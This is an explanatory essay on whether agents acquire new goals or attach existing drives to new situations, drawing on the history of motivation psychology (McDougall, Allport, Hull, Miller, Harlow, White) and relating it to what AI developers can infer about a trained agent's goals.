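# Do agents acquire new goals, or attach the drives they already have to new situations?

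## What the two explanations say, and what would tell them apart

Motivation is what leads an animal or a person to do one thing rather than another, and to keep doing it. Hungry rats look for food and frightened rats hide without being taught, but nobody is born wanting to win at chess or to see a particular football club promoted. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about where such wants come from. Since about 2019, researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make artificial agents pursue what their designers intend, have argued about this too, because a trained agent can also end up pursuing things that nobody explicitly wrote into it.

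According to the drive-mapping account, new goals mostly arise when an animal links the drives and emotions it already has to new situations that satisfy them. A drive here is a motivational tendency, such as hunger, fear or curiosity, that is present without the learning in question and has its own conditions for being aroused and satisfied. A goal is an outcome that an agent represents and selects its actions to bring about. On this account, the chess player has found that chess is a way to feel competent or to have company. According to the new-content account, learning can create motivation that neither serves an existing drive nor depends on one. The player may have started for the company, but now wants to play good chess and would still want to if it no longer brought company or a feeling of competence.

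Both views have current support. In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, Sotala traces the motive for playing computer games, which no hunter-gatherer did, to desires that hunter-gatherers already had: to pass the time, enjoy a good story, socialise or feel competent. O'Reilly (2020), in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, holds that core biological needs ultimately drive human goals and counts social connection among the basic outcomes, though he lists the learning of novel goal states as an open question. On the other side, people spend scarce time and effort on sudoku and foot races, which do little for immediate survival, and Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, find it hard to reconcile the diversity of such rewards with the slow pace of evolution. This is only weak evidence for new goals, since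 a few broad drives could produce a great variety of pursuits.

Some of the disagreement comes from a difference in scope. The drive-mapping account is about most new goals, while the new-content account is about whether learning can ever produce a goal that doesn't depend on an existing drive. One well-documented goal of that kind would establish the new-content account, but it would take many to seriously weaken the drive-mapping account. Both accounts could therefore be true, and people who seem to disagree may differ only about how common such goals are.

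For any single goal, though, the two explanations make opposite predictions. If drive mapping is right, the goal serves some drive, so satisfying that drive another way, or cutting the connection between the two, should make the goal fade once the agent has had time to learn of the change. If the new-content account is right, the goal should persist in both cases. Evidence that the goal grew out of a drive does not decide between them, because supporters of new content can accept it. The psychologist Gordon Allport used the term "functional autonomy" for motives that continue after the drive they grew from has stopped supporting them.

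### Beliefs, learned values and rewards

Reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of how an agent learns from reward, separates three things that experience might change. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, illustrates two of them: beliefs about the world, and the reward function, which is the rule that turns events into reward. In the example, a person believes that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. Their reward function assigns 10 to the chocolate and 0 to the fridge, so opening the fridge is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If somebody moves the chocolate to a cupboard and the person finds out, they go to the cupboard instead, because their belief has changed but their reward function has not.

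The third thing is a learned value, a stored prediction of how much reward a situation or action will lead to. An agent that stores such predictions does not have to work through the consequences afresh each time. Rigoli points to chess, where planning a move by combining all the possibilities is computationally hopeless, and suggests that hunting was probably no simpler for our ancestors. A common formula for how a stored prediction forms is the Rescorla–Wagner rule:

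V(t + 1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

V(t) is the current value of a cue, R(t) is the reward that arrives, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference in the brackets is the prediction error. Each experience moves the cue's value a fraction α of the way towards the reward.

Food is a primary reward, which means it reinforces behaviour without first being paired with another reward. A light that comes on before food has no value to a rat at first, but after enough pairings the rat will press a lever that produces only the light. The light has become a conditioned reinforcer, which reinforces behaviour because it was paired with a primary reward. If food never follows the light again, the reward R(t) stays at 0, the light's stored value shrinks, and the rat gradually stops pressing. Psychologists call this extinction.

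Designers choose an artificial agent's reward function, but it is much less clear what determines an animal's, which is largely innate. Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?* lists this among the open challenges for reinforcement learning as a model of animals. In these terms, the new-content account is the claim that learning can change the reward function itself.

### Four changes that all look like a new goal

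People speak of "a new goal" in at least four cases, and evidence for one easily passes for evidence of another.

- A new means to an old end. A rat learns that a lever delivers food, and starts pressing it. Only its beliefs about the world have changed.
- A new object for an old drive. A rat that has never met chocolate tries some and looks for it from then on. The chocolate does not lead to anything further; it satisfies hunger itself. Sotala's computer games belong here, if he is right about them.
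- A learned value that persists without being recalculated. The rat keeps going to a corner of the cage where food used to appear, because the stored value of that corner is still high.
- A new source of reward. An outcome that was once neutral now rewards the animal in its own right, and the drives that helped to make it rewarding no longer make any difference to it.

Only a new source of reward is new content. The word "goal" tends to hide this. A volunteer whom an experimenter has told to read out words while ignoring their colours has the goal of reading the words. But as Rigoli points out, success may matter to the volunteer only as a means to feeling capable, avoiding boredom or earning the experimenter's admiration. (He prefers the word "end" for this reason.)

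Suppose a rat can exchange a token for food one step later. Food is worth 10 to the rat when it is hungry and 1 when it is full, and a delay of one step multiplies value by 0.9. The token is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to a hungry rat. That value is the same whether the rat works it out on the spot, has it stored from past exchanges, or has come to want tokens for their own sake, so we can't tell which is happening by watching a hungry rat.

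Suppose the rat then eats a large meal. If it recalculates, the token's value drops to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A stored value stays at 9, because only new experience with tokens can change it and the rat has had none. An independent goal also stays at 9. The meal therefore distinguishes a recalculated value from the other two, provided the experimenter gives no food during the test (a test "in extinction"), so that the rat can't learn anything new about the exchange. Devaluation experiments on real animals follow this logic.

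Separating a stored value from an independent goal takes longer. The experimenter lets the rat get hungry again and stops accepting the tokens. With a learning rate of 0.2, a stored value shrinks by a fifth with every useless token, from 9 to 7.2, then 5.76, reaching about 1 after ten tokens and 0.1 after twenty. A rat that recalculates stops seeking tokens as soon as it learns that they can't be exchanged. The value of an independent goal stays at 9 however long this goes on, because the token is now itself a source of reward. R(t) is 9 every time the rat gets one, so the prediction error is zero.

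| What the token is to the rat | Hungry, tokens buy food | Just after a meal | Hungry again, after many useless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A means to food, recalculated | 9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A stored value | 9 | 9 | close to 0 |
| An object for another drive, such as gnawing | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| An independent goal | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The gnawing row complicates the comparison. If the tokens are wooden and the rat likes to gnaw them, it will keep valuing them after a meal and after any number of failed exchanges, even though it has acquired no new goal. Two further checks would expose this. The experimenter can give the rat all the wood it wants and see whether it still works for tokens, or offer tokens to rats that never traded them for food. If those untrained rats work just as hard, trading did not create the motive.

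Real experiments bring other complications. A rat that still wants the token after a meal may not know yet that food is worth less on a full stomach, which rats have to learn by eating when full. A rat that has stopped pressing during extinction has not necessarily lost the value, because, as Rigoli notes, a conditioned response that has died out in one chamber can reappear in another. He says it is still an open question whether this holds for conditioned reinforcers. And if the token also buys water, a full but thirsty rat will want it just by recalculating its value. This problem is greatest with money. Nobody can sate a person with everything that money buys, so the fact that rich people go on earning is weak evidence about whether they have come to want money for its own sake.

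Rigoli himself counts a stored value as a real change in the reward function once it guides choice. His main evidence is that rats worked for a cue even after sickness had put them off the food it used to signal. He anticipates the objection that a stored prediction of reward cannot, by definition, be part of the reward function, and replies that anyone open to learned reward functions has to be open to this. His reply has some force, since such a rat does not seem to be after the food when it chooses. But the finding only distinguishes 9 from 0.9. Rigoli also reports that conditioned reinforcers gradually stop motivating choice when the animal keeps meeting them without the primary reward, as we would expect of a stored value but not of an independent goal. Evidence for new content in the full sense would have to include motivation that survives long extinction, with other drives ruled out.

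### When a drive counts as an explanation

The gnawing rat also shows how the drive-mapping account could become impossible to refute. Whenever a goal outlasts the drive it came from, a defender can name another drive. If a drive to gnaw doesn't explain the behavior, the defender can propose a drive for novelty, and if that fails, a drive to collect tokens. But if token-collecting is the only evidence for that last drive, proposing it doesn't explain the behavior.

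The account is testable only if there is evidence for each drive it cites apart from the behaviour the drive is meant to explain. Without such evidence the explanation is circular, which is a familiar worry in the field. Schultheiss and Wirth (2018) consider the ability to get past circular explanations a major advantage of the biological approach to motivation. For example, a researcher can raise or lower the activity of one chemical messenger in one small area of the brain and see how the animal's learning or its response to reward changes. Less invasive studies can also provide evidence. They could show that the supposed drive grows with deprivation and shrinks with satisfaction, appears in infants who have had little chance to learn it, or predicts what the animal does in an unrelated setting.

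How much this rule weakens the drive-mapping account depends on which drives pass it. The psychologist Abraham Maslow's list of innate human motives starts with bodily needs and safety and goes up to beauty, order and the fulfilment of one's talents. With a list that long, almost any human goal would fall under some drive. Rigoli is stricter. Beyond bodily needs, he finds evidence for at least two groups of innate motives: social ones, which very young children show in every culture studied, and cognitive ones such as curiosity. He later allows that attraction to novelty might be better classed as acquired, so even curiosity's place among the innate motives is not entirely certain.

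A comment in the discussion of *LLM AGI may reason about its goals*, an essay on how language-model agents might come to revise their aims, cites hunger strikers as people whose goals came originally from drives that kept them alive, and who then reasoned their way to new goals strong enough to override the old ones. But a hunger strike directly shows only that hunger is not in control, and the strikers may be acting on another existing drive, such as loyalty to comrades or anger. A defender of drive mapping who makes this argument needs some evidence that loyalty or anger is at work in these particular strikers, and a prediction, perhaps that a striker whose comrades all gave up and went home would soon start eating. Explanations of why people play computer games need the same kind of support. There is independent evidence that people have drives for company and competence, but it doesn't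 show that these drives keep a given player playing. If they do, the player should lose interest when other activities supply plenty of both.

### Why the answer matters for artificial agents

The dispute bears on how much developers can infer about what an agent will care about from the reward function they trained it with. If training teaches an agent only new means and new objects for tendencies it already has, a developer who knows those tendencies knows roughly what the agent will care about in a new setting, even if its actions there look unfamiliar. If training can also create new sources of motivation, knowing the existing tendencies is not enough, and examining the reward function will not reveal the new ones.

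The animal tests need adapting for artificial agents. An animal's stored value for a token falls once the token becomes useless, because the animal keeps learning. Many artificial agents stop learning when their developers release them, so a stored value of 9 would stay at 9 however many useless tokens the agent collected. That value would affect behavior just as an independent goal would, and only further training could distinguish the two. The idea of a drive also needs adapting, because a language model has nothing like hunger. When developers train a text-predicting model to act as an assistant, the closest thing to a drive is whatever tendency the model already had from predicting text.

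*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay on AI risk, grants that the less human-like an AI's motivations are, the harder it is for people to predict how they will apply in a particular case. It is still fairly hopeful, because if a messy mix of strange drives leads current systems to behave acceptably in unfamiliar situations, a similar mix might do the same in more powerful systems. How reassuring this is depends on how unfamiliar the situations were. If an agent has only faced conditions like those of its training, every hypothesis predicts the same behaviour, as with the hungry rat.

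## Instincts, self-sustaining motives and learned fear, 1908 to 1954

The British psychologist William McDougall set out an early and unusually detailed version of the drive-mapping account in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908). He held that a small number of inherited instincts motivate everything people think and do. The book reached its 23rd edition in 1936, and Richards (2008), in a retrospective with the same title, calls it the most successful psychology book ever by a British author.

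McDougall defined an instinct as a disposition to notice objects of a certain kind, to feel a particular emotion on perceiving them, and to act towards them in a particular way, or at least to feel an impulse to do so. Fear goes with flight, anger with fighting, and "tender emotion" with protecting the young. McDougall thought that experience could change what triggers an instinct and which movements it leads to, but that its emotional core stayed the same for life. On this view, a man who reaches for his sword feels the same anger as a child who hits out.

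Birds on an uninhabited island show no fear of people at first, but once men arrive and shoot at them, the mere sight of a man soon puts them to flight. McDougall thought this sight had probably become directly connected to the fear that loud noises innately arouse. He rejected the idea that the birds reason about the danger, and he doubted that the sight of a man has to remind them of the gunshots. The birds now avoid something that once meant nothing to them, and they can do so without thinking of what it leads to, but their motive is still fear.

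McDougall borrowed Alexander Shand's idea of a "sentiment" to explain attachments to particular people and things. A sentiment is a set of emotional tendencies that experience has organised around one object. Somebody who loves a child is liable to feel tenderness in its presence, fear when it is in danger, anger when someone threatens it and joy when it does well. Hatred involves some of the same emotions in other circumstances, so that the hated person's injury brings joy and his good luck brings anger. McDougall held that sentiments grow through experience and are not inherited, although he admitted that a mother's love for her child might almost seem innate. He argued that even religious reverence is a compound of wonder, submissiveness, fear and tenderness. A supporter's devotion to one football club would fit this scheme easily, as a new combination of old feelings attached to a new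 object.

Critics objected that psychologists could always add another instinct to the list. McDougall's own list, as Robert Woodworth reproduced it in *Dynamic Psychology* (1918), has about a dozen main entries, including fear, anger and hunger but also self-assertion, construction and collecting. By 1924 the sociologist Luther Bernard had found several thousand supposed instincts in the literature. Edwin Holt joked in 1931 that a man who twiddles his thumbs must have a thumb-twiddling instinct, and a man who doesn't must have an instinct for not twiddling them. McDougall himself had earlier complained that other writers used the word as a cloak for ignorance, quoting a political writer who thought the Russians were "rapidly acquiring a political instinct".

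McDougall had a partial defence against the charge, because he looked for each instinct in other animals and in people everywhere. This is the kind of independent evidence a drive explanation needs, and it is good evidence for fear and anger. It helps less in deciding which instinct lies behind a given human interest. A man who collects ornaments could be following the collecting instinct on McDougall's list, yet Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, reports that McDougall's theory derived such collectors' enthusiasm from the parental instinct. If either instinct can explain the collecting, it's hard to see what observation of the collector could count against the theory.

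### Motives that outgrow their origins

Woodworth, an American psychologist, agreed with McDougall that people have instincts, but denied that instincts are the only source of motivation. He separated how a person does something, which he called the problem of mechanism, from why they do it, which he called the problem of drive. In the case of a baseball pitcher, mechanism covers how he judges the distance and the curve, while drive covers why he is playing at all and why he tries harder against one batter than another.

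Woodworth then argued that drives and mechanisms do not differ in kind. A hunting dog that loses the trail searches until it finds it again, although nothing outside the dog is prompting the search. Woodworth inferred that the sight or smell of prey had aroused the dog's mechanism for catching and eating, and that this mechanism was driving the search because it was still active and could not finish. On this view, a drive is just a mechanism that is already active and is stimulating others. If so, there is no obvious reason why only inherited mechanisms could act as drives, and a learned skill might also supply its own.

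Woodworth's evidence came mostly from watching people become absorbed in what they do. Rivalry may get children to start singing lessons, but the unmusical ones soon drop out, while the musical ones continue without further prodding. A performer who keeps thinking about impressing the audience may break down. People learning to type get stuck at a low level unless they become interested in the typing itself. Woodworth concluded that people do an activity well only if an interest in it replaces the motive that led them to it. He wrote that chess players are driven by an interest in chess, acquired in learning the game, rather than by general curiosity.

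These observations show that people working on a hard task aim at the task, but not that their interest would survive if it stopped satisfying anything else, because nobody had tried to remove the other satisfactions. Some of Woodworth's own views also helped his opponents. He thought that a musical child has a native interest in music that comes with the native talent, which lengthens the list of innate motives and leaves fewer to be explained by learning. He also attributed many acquired interests to a general human liking for overcoming difficulties, which a defender of drive mapping could call a drive.

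Allport went further and took functional autonomy to be the normal condition of adult motives. He compared these motives to a full-grown tree, which no longer depends on its seed. In his examples, a former sailor who went to sea to earn a living still longs for it after becoming a wealthy banker. A craftsman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when nobody praises good work any more and it costs him money. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and ends up absorbed in the subject for life. A mother who did not want her child looks after it at first for fear of the neighbours, but comes to love it and stands by it even when it grows up to be a criminal and a burden to her.

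McDougall had a good objection to this. If skills can turn into drives, the best-practised skills should be the strongest drives, yet nobody feels a powerful urge to walk or get dressed. Allport replied that only an unfinished skill drives anybody. Toddlers walk for the sake of walking, but stop doing so once walking is automatic. Adults' interests in art, science and love keep their force because nobody ever finishes with them. This accounts for walking, but it narrows the principle considerably and no longer covers some of Allport's own examples, such as misers, nervous tics and phobias, which don't involve perfecting a skill.

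Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it after eating their fill, and rats that had learned a long path to a goal kept using it for a while after learning a shorter one. Willard Olson put collodion, an irritating film, on rats' ears twice, four days apart. About a month after the start, the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often, though a microscope no longer showed any irritation. Olson didn't establish whether the extra cleaning was permanent. These results don't establish Allport's conclusion. A rat that runs to the food box on a full stomach may be using a stored value that the meal has not changed, and taking the old path and cleaning the ears are at least as likely to be habits, which don't depend on representing an outcome.

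David McClelland made the general form of this reply in 1942, suggesting that what Allport called autonomy might just be slow extinction. Research on extinction gives some reasons why it could be very slow in ordinary life. The textbook chapter *Resistance to Extinction* attributes to Mowrer and Jones one classical theory, that an animal stops responding when it learns to tell the new situation, where responses go unrewarded, from the old one. If the reward always came irregularly, as praise for good work does, a long run without it is hard to tell from what went before.

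McClelland's reply answers some of Allport's examples better than others. The ex-sailor's longing hardly needs functional autonomy, because a stored value falls only with experience, and a man who now works in a bank never experiences going to sea without pay. The mother is also a weak example, since McDougall could say that the child aroused her parental instinct a little late. The craftsman is harder to explain. He does careful work every day, although by Allport's account the old rewards have gone. If his standards held for decades, slow extinction would begin to seem an implausible explanation. But Allport described a type of person, not an actual craftsman he had studied, and he did not rule out that the man takes pride in being good at something.

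### Hull's theory and the chimpanzees' tokens

Through the 1930s and 1940s Clark Hull, at Yale, tried to put questions like these on an experimental footing. In his theory a bodily need, such as a lack of food, produces a drive, and whatever reduces the drive rewards the behaviour that came just before. In simplified form, the strength of a response is

E = H × D

where H is the strength of the habit, which grows with each rewarded repetition, and D is the level of drive. A habit of 0.8 with a drive of 0.5 gives a response strength of 0.4. With no drive at all, the same habit gives 0. The rats that ran on a full stomach are therefore a problem for the theory, although Hull had a way out. He let other needs contribute to D, so a rat full of food may still have some drive left over from thirst, say.

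His colleague Neal Miller studied how people and animals come to want things that meet no bodily need. According to *Learning and Motivation*, a web page about Miller's work, he and John Dollard held that to learn to get what one wants, a person must want something, notice something, do something and get something. Drive reduction is a claim about the last of these requirements. In its strong form, according to *Miller, Neal Elgar*, an encyclopedia article, an event can reinforce a response only if it follows the response immediately and either soon leads to a drop in the drive behind the response or is closely associated with such a drop later on. The condition about association allows for learned rewards such as money.

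John Wolfe (1936) had already studied something very like money. He taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine that gave them grapes. He then let them earn chips by lifting a weighted lever, and they worked for chips roughly as readily as for grapes. They also worked for chips they could spend only later. A blue chip bought two grapes, a white one bought one, and a brass one bought nothing, and the chimpanzees came to prefer the chips that bought more. When one colour bought food and another bought water, hungry chimpanzees mostly chose the food chips and thirsty ones the water chips.

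A poker chip can become a conditioned reinforcer strong enough to support hard work, but there is little sign in these experiments that the chimpanzees came to want chips for their own sake. They valued brass chips less than white ones, and their preference between food chips and water chips followed their needs. We would expect this if the chips were a means to food or water. If the animals had used both kinds of chip while hungry and while thirsty, they could also have learned a separate value for each chip in each state, but their choices would still depend on their drives.

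### Rats that learned to escape from a harmless room

The token experiments were about learned rewards. Miller (1948) asked whether a *drive* could be learned, so that a once neutral place would make an animal restless and ready to learn something new, rewarded by the relief of leaving.

Miller used a box with two compartments, a white one with a metal grid for a floor and a black one without a grid. At first, the 25 rats showed no strong preference between them. He then shocked the rats in the white compartment and let them escape through an open door into the black one. After a number of these trials, they ran out of the white compartment even when the shock was off.

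To test whether the rats were just repeating an old habit, like the rats that Allport cited, Miller closed the door. He gave no more shocks, and a rat could open the door only by turning a small wheel above it. Over 16 trials, 13 of the 25 rats learned to turn the wheel and got faster at it. Many of the others crouched rigidly, which interfered with learning. Miller then disconnected the wheel so that only a bar opened the door. The successful rats gradually stopped turning the wheel and learned to press the bar. Control tests showed that these results depended on the earlier shocks having been reasonably strong.

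The experiment is convincing because the task changed. The rat had never been shocked for failing to turn the wheel or press the bar, and it got no food or other primary reward for succeeding. Success only let it leave a white box that could no longer hurt it. Fear of the box can explain why a rat would learn a new response to get out, but habit can't.

This experiment is very strong evidence for drive mapping. The white box came to motivate the rats, and their new goals of turning the wheel and then pressing the bar depended on this. But the motive was fear, which the rats already had. McDougall's island birds are an example of the same process, though the laboratory experiment tested it much better.

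### Why the dogs kept jumping

One result from the same period looks more like functional autonomy. Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne (1953) trained dogs in a box divided by a barrier. A signal came on, and ten seconds later the floor delivered a very strong shock. A dog could escape the shock by jumping the barrier, or avoid it by jumping within the ten seconds. The dogs soon learned to avoid it. The experimenters then turned the shock off for good but kept giving the signal.

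After 200 trials without shock the dogs were still jumping, and they tended to jump sooner than before. The experimenters tried blocking the jump with a sheet of glass on some trials. They also tried punishing the jump with a shock on the side where the dogs landed. Either method alone stopped only a minority, and many of the punished dogs kept jumping into the shock. Using both methods together stopped most of the dogs.

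If extinction is the test of whether a motive depends on its original reward, these dogs' motive for jumping appears not to. Their persistence is also puzzling under Miller's theory. Dogs that had mastered the task often looked calm, so it wasn't obvious that they still had any fear for the jump to reduce. If they did fear the signal, 200 signals without a shock should have taught them not to.

Solomon and Wynne suggested part of an answer in 1954: a dog that jumps quickly leaves before much fear has built up, so the fear gets little chance to extinguish. In 1973 Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed that the dog expects no shock if it jumps and a shock if it stays. Each time it jumps there is no shock, as it expected. It could find out that staying is now safe only by staying, which it never does.

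On this explanation, ordinary extinction trials leave the connection between jumping and safety intact, because as far as the dog can tell, jumping works every time. The dog is more like a rat whose tokens can still be exchanged for food than one whose tokens have become useless. Later experiments support this. When researchers keep a rat in the apparatus and prevent the avoidance response for long enough, so that the rat has to experience the signal without a shock, the response usually dies out much faster. Therapists use the same procedure for compulsions, for example by having someone who fears contamination touch a dirty surface and then not wash. The glass barrier may have worked poorly by itself because it blocked the jump on only some trials. The severity of the shock probably mattered too, since animals trained with milder shocks often do stop avoiding under ordinary extinction.

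The dogs show how an old motive can persist indefinitely when the behaviour it produces keeps the animal from learning that things have changed, but they are not good evidence for a new source of motivation. Some of Allport's cases may have the same explanation, especially the phobias, and perhaps the miser, if he has never tried spending freely to see whether it ruins him. The same applies to artificial agents. An agent that has learned to avoid some state and always does so collects no new data about it, so further training on its own experience may leave the value it learned for that state unchanged.

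### The hunger that could not be learned

If a white box can make a rat afraid, it seems a box in which a rat has often been hungry should make the rat hungry. Psychologists in Hull's tradition had reason to hope this was true, because they could then derive many human wants from a few bodily needs.

Myers and Miller (1954) tested this with much the same method Miller had used for fear. Hungry rats learned to go from one compartment to the other, where they found food. Different groups had different numbers of these trials, and one group had none. The experimenters then fed all the rats fully and made them learn a new response to open the door between the compartments. If the first compartment had come to arouse something like hunger, the rats with many food trials should have learned best.

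The fed rats learned the new response, but rats that had never found food in the apparatus learned it equally well, so the earlier hunger and food had made no difference. Myers and Miller concluded that the rats were working for the chance to explore. Without the untrained group, the experiment would have looked like clear evidence of learned hunger.

Another test of the idea gave a positive result that did not replicate. In 1953 Calvin, Bicknell and Sperling repeatedly put rats in a box, some after 22 hours without food and others after only one hour. They reported that the hungrier group later ate more in that box. Siegel and MacDonnell repeated the experiment the next year and did not find the difference.

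A plausible reason for the asymmetry is that an animal can predict shock more easily than hunger. Shock hurts at once, so whatever comes just before it is a good warning, and an animal that learns the warning quickly can save itself. Hunger builds up over hours, and no sight or sound marks its arrival. A rat in a hunger experiment is usually hungry before the experimenter puts it in the box and would be just as hungry anywhere else, so the box is a poor predictor of hunger.

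Harvey Weingarten's experiments in the 1980s support this, and also limit the negative finding. Weingarten gave hungry rats a signal just before food arrived. Later, when the rats had as much food as they wanted, the signal still made them eat. So cues can arouse appetite in an animal that isn't short of food, at least if they have signalled *food*. The researchers of the 1950s failed to find a cue that had accompanied deprivation and could then act as a drive, motivating a fed animal to learn something new as the white box had motivated Miller's frightened rats.

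One response to the asymmetry was to use fear to explain more motives. Judson Brown suggested in 1953 that what we call a desire for money may be a learned tendency to feel anxious when money is short, perhaps picked up from worried parents. Earning money then relieves the anxiety. This is an alternative to Allport's account of the miser, and unlike some drive explanations it could be proved wrong, since it implies that people who have learned to feel secure should lose much of their interest in getting richer. It is less good at explaining why a student falls in love with a subject, or why people pursue other things they don't seem afraid to go without.

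Drive reduction in its strong form did not last. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) describes how psychologists largely replaced drives with incentives in their explanations of motivation, though he notes that the older idea still appears in reward neuroscience. Myers and Miller's untrained rats were already a problem for the theory. They were full and had not been shocked, but they still learned to open a door when the only reward was access to the other side of the box. This reduced no obvious need in Hull's theory, and over the next few years experimenters argued that curiosity and the comfort of contact were drives in their own right.

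## More drives, and limits on what they attach to, 1950 to 1990

In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby gave hungry rats saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. The rats drank a great deal of it and learned which arm of a maze led to it. This was awkward for Hull's theory that rewards work by reducing a need, because the rats needed food as much afterwards as before, and it is hard to say what need the saccharin had reduced.

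Colavita (1968), in *Saccharine preference in rats as a function of age and early experience*, gave rats saccharin on 165 successive days and found no decline in their preference for it over tap water. This is evidence against a reply that a defender of Hull could make, that sweetness was a conditioned reinforcer which the rats had learned to associate with food while drinking their mother's milk. If it were, they should have lost interest after enough sweet water that never fed them. Earlier experience with saccharin also made little or no difference. Thirst doesn't explain the result either, because other rats ran down an alley 250 times for dry pellets of saccharin and clay without any sign of extinction.

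Warren and Warren (1966), in *Soluble Saccharin Preference*, argued that the preference for saccharin persists for a nutritional reason after all. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, found that sweetness alone is enough to make animals prefer a drink and take more of it. But it reinforced behaviour much less than sugar did, and animals worked harder over time only for sugar. Studies in which animals chose directly between saccharin and a sugar have had mixed results. Food-restricted rats in *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion* came to choose saccharin over glucose, while mice in *Deletion of the sodium leak channel NALCN in dopamine neurons* clearly preferred sucrose to saccharin.

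The most likely explanation is that sweetness and calories are separate rewards. Scientific American describes mice with a mutation that stops them tasting sweetness. At first they lacked normal mice's strong preference for sugar water, but after six days of alternating between sugar water and plain water, they drank significantly more of the sugar water. Garvin Holman reported a similar result in 1968. According to Sclafani's commentary in *Ingestive Classics* (2016), Holman's rats learned to prefer a calorie-free flavour when he followed it with food pumped straight into their stomachs. Sweetness therefore looks like an innate reward that Hull's theory left out, and animals that learn to prefer a flavour like Holman's are attaching an existing drive to something new.

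### Puzzles, windows and curiosity

Also in 1950, Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles made of pins, hooks and hasps. The monkeys got no reward for opening them, but they kept solving them and got better at it. Three years later his student Robert Butler shut monkeys in a dimly lit box with two small doors, one yellow and one blue. They learned to push the door of the correct colour when their only reward was a look outside. According to Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a textbook page, seeing a toy train was a stronger incentive than seeing a bowl of fruit, which makes it less likely that the monkeys were just checking for food.

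Butler's later review, *Stimulation Drives*, gives independent evidence of a drive to explore. The tendency grows with deprivation. Experimenters kept monkeys in an empty lit box for two, four or eight hours, and the longer they had gone without a view, the more often they opened the door once they could. The tendency also declines with satisfaction, since rats and chimpanzees soon tire of a new object but regain interest when given a different one. It appears very early, as infant monkeys handle objects within days of birth.

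One experiment that Butler describes tested whether animals explore only because familiar surroundings are unpleasant, which would make exploration a kind of escape, like that of Miller's rats from the white box. The experimenters held rats behind glass in the stem of a T-shaped maze, where they could see one black arm and one white arm. They then took the rats out and replaced one arm so that both were the same colour. Nearly all the rats entered the arm that had changed. A dislike of the familiar gave them no reason to prefer that arm, because they had just seen both colours for equally long.

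Butler still doubted that "curiosity" was the right name. Mice, rats and monkeys in the dark will press a lever just to turn on a light briefly, and monkeys watch a film for longer if it is in focus, in colour and the right way up. He preferred to speak of a drive for stimulation and for changes in stimulation, with learning as a by-product. The distinction matters for drive mapping because a drive for information and a drive for stimulation would attach to different things. An animal with only the second could be content with flashing lights that taught it nothing. Humphrey (1972) pointed out in a paper on monkeys' visual preferences that showing that an animal prefers one sight to another doesn't establish why. There is good evidence for an innate drive here, but its exact content is much less certain.

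### The cloth mother

Most psychologists in the 1950s thought that an infant comes to love its mother because she feeds it. Harlow (1958), in *The Nature of Love*, tested this by separating eight newborn monkeys from their mothers and giving each two artificial mothers. One was made of wire mesh and the other was covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth. Both were warm. For four of the infants only the cloth mother gave milk, and for the other four only the wire mother did.

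Both groups of infants spent far more time on the cloth mother. Those fed by the wire mother responded to her less and less as they grew older, when they should have responded more if affection came from associating her with food. When Harlow frightened the infants with a moving toy bear, they went to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them.

Harlow argued that affection can't be a derived drive, because conditioned reinforcers lose their power fairly quickly once food stops following them, while affection lasts. His argument resembles the case for functional autonomy. But the cloth mother stayed soft, so she kept rewarding the infant monkeys directly, like the wooden token that a rat values because it likes to gnaw. Harlow had earlier noticed separate evidence for a drive to cling. Infant monkeys clung to the gauze pads on their cage floors and had tantrums when staff took the pads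 away to clean them.

After about 165 days Harlow took the surrogates away and tested four of the monkeys at intervals for six months. They showed little or no loss of interest in the cloth mother. In many of the tests they could still climb onto her, so this was not extinction. In some later sessions he covered her with a clear plastic box, and the monkeys were much calmer than when she was absent, even though they could not touch her. The sight of her had evidently acquired some value of its own. Harlow would have had to keep showing her without contact for much longer to find out whether that value depended on contact.

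Harlow overstated one result when he called nursing a variable of negligible importance. When he and Stephen Suomi later offered infants two cloth surrogates, for the first few months the infants preferred the one that gave milk. Monkeys that grew up with only a cloth mother were also badly disturbed in their dealings with other monkeys, so attachment involves more than contact.

The drive to cling seems to be innate, but the infant monkeys in Harlow's 1958 experiments had to learn which object made them feel safe. Soft cloth alone was not enough. When Harlow put them in a strange room without the cloth mother, they often clutched a cloth diaper he had left there, but it never calmed them. Monkeys raised without a surrogate got no comfort from a cloth mother at first. When Harlow put one in their cages when they were 250 days old, they screamed and kept away, but within ten days they were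 spending about nine hours a day on her.

### White's competence motive

Robert White's *Motivation reconsidered* (1959) proposed that much exploration, manipulation and play comes from one motive, to have effects on the world, which he called "effectance". Psych Web's *Competence motivation* describes it as a motive to be competent, meaning able to deal effectively with one's surroundings. On this view, a baby who drops a spoon over and over is practising, and enjoys making things happen. Unlike hunger, the motive doesn't come from a deficit that the animal has to correct.

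Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) credit Woodworth, who wrote of the "pleasure of being a cause", with anticipating White's idea. They also credit him with suggesting that drives such as hunger often interrupt this spontaneous activity rather than produce it. If White is right, an innate motive may explain the absorption of the singers, typists and chess players whom Woodworth cited as evidence for learned drives, and possibly that of Allport's craftsman.

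A motive this broad needs independent evidence even more than curiosity does. Mice prefer a lever that moves to one that doesn't, but they may like having more to feel rather than having control. In 1972 John Watson and Craig Ramey separated these explanations by giving eight-week-old babies a mobile that turned when they pressed their heads on a pillow. These babies pressed more over the following two weeks, and their mothers reported a lot of smiling and cooing. Babies whose mobile turned regardless of what they did didn't press more. Both groups saw a moving mobile, so the difference must come from control over it.

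This is decent evidence that babies enjoy having an effect. It doesn't show that the same enjoyment keeps a sixty-year-old craftsman careful.

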